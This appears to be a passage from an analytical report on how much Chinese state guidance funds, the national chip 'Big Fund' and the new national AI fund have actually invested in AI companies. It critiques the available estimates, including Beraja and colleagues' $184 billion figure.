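Zero2IPO's 2019 report, which described AI funds in regions with few AI companies, also said that some local managers got around restrictions on which industries they could invest in by choosing projects that barely met the rules. A fund with "AI" in its name may therefore own stakes in companies that have little to do with AI. Adding up the sizes of such funds would count that money as AI investment and miss general technology funds' investments in AI companies. Zero2IPO did not say how many regions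 it meant or how much money was involved.

Guan Qingyou, chief economist of a financial research institute, argued in the same year that guidance funds could hardly join the best deals because their procedures were burdensome and their application cycles too long. His example was SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, which raised more than 3.5 billion yuan in two funding rounds between July and November 2017 and another 15 billion yuan between April and September 2018. The investors included Qualcomm, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and firms linked to Alibaba.

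Guan's explanation is plausible, since Zero2IPO also described several layers of approval for sub-fund investments. But he did not name any guidance fund that tried to invest in SenseTime and ran out of time. A company that can raise 15 billion yuan in five months has little need for public money, so its absence from a guidance fund's portfolio is not clearly a failure.

Some state investors reached fast-growing companies. Tang Xuefeng, general manager of a large state-owned fund, said in 2017 that the Beijing investment firm E-Town had invested indirectly in the ride-hailing company DiDi and the delivery company Meituan. He thought an ordinary local state fund would lack the contacts and negotiating skill to do the same.

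### The national chip fund

CSET's study has more financial detail on semiconductors, although it gives ownership shares rather than amounts. The figures come from Jiang Liang's 2018 commentary on the first phase of the national chip fund, often called the "Big Fund". The Ministry of Finance held 25.95 percent, China Development Bank Capital held 23.07 percent, China National Tobacco held 14.42 percent, and E-Town and China Mobile held 7.21 percent each.

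These five investors held 77.86 percent of the fund, so the state dominated it. The list does not cover the holders of the other 22.14 percent, so it cannot prove Jiang's claim that no private capital took part.

The study's notes include a 2018 newspaper headline predicting that the second phase would exceed 150 billion yuan, but the headline does not show how much money was raised.

The third phase of China's Big Fund was registered on 24 May 2024, after CSET's study, with capital of 344 billion yuan from 19 shareholders, according to TechNode's *China’s Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024). The Ministry of Finance holds 17.44 percent (about 60 billion yuan), and China Development Bank Capital holds 10.47 percent (about 36 billion yuan). Zhang (2024) reported in *China Sets Up Largest of Three Chip-Focused Big Funds With USD47.5 Billion* that the money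 came from state-owned banks and companies.

Registered capital in China is generally subscribed capital, so the 344 billion yuan figure doesn't show how much money the fund has received. But The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, wrote that the fund "has amassed" this sum.

The Big Fund's earlier phases are now selling some of their holdings. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) describes a series of sales of shares in listed chipmakers early that year. Adding up the original sizes of all three phases would therefore overstate the fund's current stake in the industry.

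None of these sums measures funding for AI alone, either. AI developers need advanced chips, but the chip industry also makes chips for cars, phones and household appliances, and the fund's registered capital does not show how much money went to each use.

### What an estimate of AI investment would require

A researcher can't tell what a fund bought from its target or registered capital. Estimating how much guidance funds have invested in AI would therefore require records of individual deals that show who invested in which company, when, and how much.

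The researcher would then need a rule for which companies count as AI companies. Including robot makers, data firms and chip designers, rather than only developers of AI models, could multiply the total even though the underlying investments were the same.

Money invested through sub-funds also has to be divided among the sub-funds' investors. If a guidance fund supplies 300 million yuan of a sub-fund's 1 billion, and the sub-fund puts 100 million into an AI company, the guidance fund's proportional share of that deal is 30 million yuan. Counting the full 100 million would credit the guidance fund with other investors' money, and if two guidance funds had backed the same sub-fund, the total could include the deal twice.

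### An estimate of $184 billion

The most detailed estimate is in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* by Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), four economists at MIT, Harvard and Oxford. They estimated that government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023, through more than 20,000 transactions.

CSET's researchers combined records from two investment databases, Zero2IPO and CVSource, with company registrations from Tianyancha, a business information service, and identified 1,863 government funds. About 73 percent of the money these funds invested went into other funds first, so the researchers used shareholder records to trace it through as many as four layers of ownership until they reached a company that produced goods or services. They linked more than 90 percent of the money to such companies.

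To identify AI companies, the researchers searched the business descriptions of about 80 million registered firms for terms such as "machine learning", "facial recognition", "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million firms matched, and the researchers identified 9,623 of these that had received the money. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the paper, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, mistakenly presents all 1.4 million as recipients.

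The search terms are very broad. In October 2026 an official from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said that China had more than 6,600 AI companies at the end of June, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). The keyword search found more than 200 times as many, and even the companies that had received government investment by 2023 were more numerous than those the ministry counted. The article doesn't give the official's definition, but it must be much narrower. A company can describe its business as automation without developing any AI, so the $184 billion is probably well above what most readers would call AI investment.

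The totals are also hard to reconcile. In one passage, Beraja and colleagues say the funds invested $912 billion, but in another they give that figure as the funds' total capital. They put AI's share of investment at 23 percent, but $184 billion is only 20 percent of $912 billion. If 23 percent is right, total investment was about $800 billion, and $912 billion could be the funds' capital. But the funds would then have invested 88 percent of their capital, which is surprisingly high given how much idle money auditors had found. The share may be so high because the investment total includes money that other investors put into sub-funds. In the paper's text, the researchers do not explain how they divided a sub-fund's investments among its backers.

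Beraja and colleagues also acknowledge that the commercial data may favour prominent, late-stage and successful deals, because much of it comes from public disclosures or from the funds themselves. They used the registration records to fill gaps, which should reduce this bias but may not remove it.

Applying their 23 percent to CSET's 4.76 trillion yuan gives about 1.1 trillion, but this is not a reliable substitute for the missing AI figure. The percentage covers money invested by 2023, while CSET's total covers money raised by early 2020, some of which the funds had not yet invested. AI investment also grew steadily from 2015, so AI's share of the total may have changed between the two dates.

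The comparison with private investors is more reliable because the same definition of AI applies to both groups. AI companies received 21 percent of private venture investment, close to the government funds' 23 percent. Government funds therefore do not appear to have favoured AI much more than the private market did.

### Did government money arrive too late?

The same data are relevant to Guan's argument about slow approvals. Of the 9,623 companies, 4,115 also received private venture capital, and about 71 percent of those received government money first. This suggests that guidance funds were not generally too slow to invest in AI companies. However, this group excludes companies that raised only private money, which guidance funds might have missed. Only about a fifth of government investments in AI companies were direct, so many funds may have avoided their own slow procedures by letting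 a sub-fund choose the company.

Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested directly. The chance of later private investment was 21 percentage points higher after direct investment by a fund from the company's own area than after indirect investment by a fund from elsewhere. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat the government's choice as a sign that a company is promising or fits future policy. But officials may have picked companies that private investors would have backed anyway, and the researchers say that political connections or corruption may also be factors.

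The evidence on performance is mixed too. Before receiving investment, companies backed by private funds had produced roughly three times as much AI software as those backed by government funds, relative to companies with no investors. Software output then grew faster in percentage terms at the government-backed companies, by around 500 percent, but they started from a lower base, and the privately backed companies still produced more in total by the end of 2023. A count of software products doesn't measure their quality or whether anyone bought them.

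### Where other evidence puts the money

Lin and Tang sorted investments by standard industry categories instead of searching for AI terms. Business services received the most money, followed by computer and electronics manufacturing, technology services and real estate. Technology services, research and software had the most deals. An AI developer could fall under software, research or technology services, so the rankings cannot be used to calculate total investment in AI. They show that a good deal of money went to industries far from the technological frontier, including real estate.

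Lin and Tang also sorted the priorities listed by each province's largest fund into ten broad fields. They found that almost every province emphasised fields such as advanced equipment, smart electric vehicles, new materials, biomedicine and big data. AI and semiconductors have their own categories, but Lin and Tang do not name either among the near-universal priorities. Tianjin's and Jiangsu's funds each list nine of the ten fields, so being listed is weak evidence that a field will receive much money.

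Still, China's leaders worry about places copying each other in making chips. Lin and Tang quote Xi Jinping's 2025 complaint that some places chase trends regardless of local conditions and start making chips because others do.

### The 1 trillion yuan venture fund

The 1 trillion yuan announced for the national venture capital guidance fund in December 2025 is a target that includes 100 billion yuan of state money. Zhu reports that the fund had 49 sub-funds and 27 investment projects at its launch. The fund has ten years to invest and another ten to sell its holdings, and finance departments are now supposed to pay in stages, so the government had little reason to hand over the full 100 billion at once. The 100 billion is best treated as a commitment unless the fund's accounts show that it has been paid.

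The remaining 900 billion yuan has to come from other investors, many of which will probably be state-owned. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to data cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026).

Neither the 1 trillion nor the 100 billion yuan is set aside for AI, though AI companies may qualify for money. At the venture fund's launch, a planning official listed chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain-computer interfaces and aerospace as areas of focus. Some early coverage presented the fund as an AI fund. Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* reported in March 2025 that it would bring in $138 billion over 20 years for advanced technology, including AI.

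Local governments also announce totals that depend on other investors. Guangzhou launched a 20 billion yuan AI fund in April 2026. Song (2026), in *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*, reported that the city would contribute a small amount to attract much more private money. The 20 billion yuan is therefore closer to a target than to money already raised.

### The national AI fund

China has a national AI fund. Ma and Tan (2025) reported in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* that the industry and finance ministries jointly established it. The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running* gives its registered capital as 60.06 billion yuan. This too is a subscribed amount, which investors may not have fully paid in. The investors are the third phase of the chip fund and a firm under a Shanghai state asset manager, so adding the AI fund's 60 billion yuan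 to the chip fund's 344 billion would count some of the same money twice.

By October 2026 the AI fund had disclosed three direct investments, according to Caixin. It put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek and an undisclosed amount into Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. It also paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14 percent of Kling AI, Kuaishou's video generation business. The two known amounts add up to 2.38 billion yuan, or 4 percent of the fund's registered capital. The true share is higher, because it includes the Moonshot investment and perhaps unannounced ones.

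The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) presented the fund as a source of money for young ventures, but these deals fit that description poorly. DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time, but the round valued it at 350 billion yuan. Moonshot was in its sixth lettered round, at a valuation of $35 billion, and the price of the Kling stake implies a value of about 123 billion yuan. Smaller investments in younger companies may have gone unreported. The fund has shown that a state investor can join deals with leading AI companies, which Guan had doubted in 2019, but a national fund backed by two ministries has advantages that a city fund lacks.
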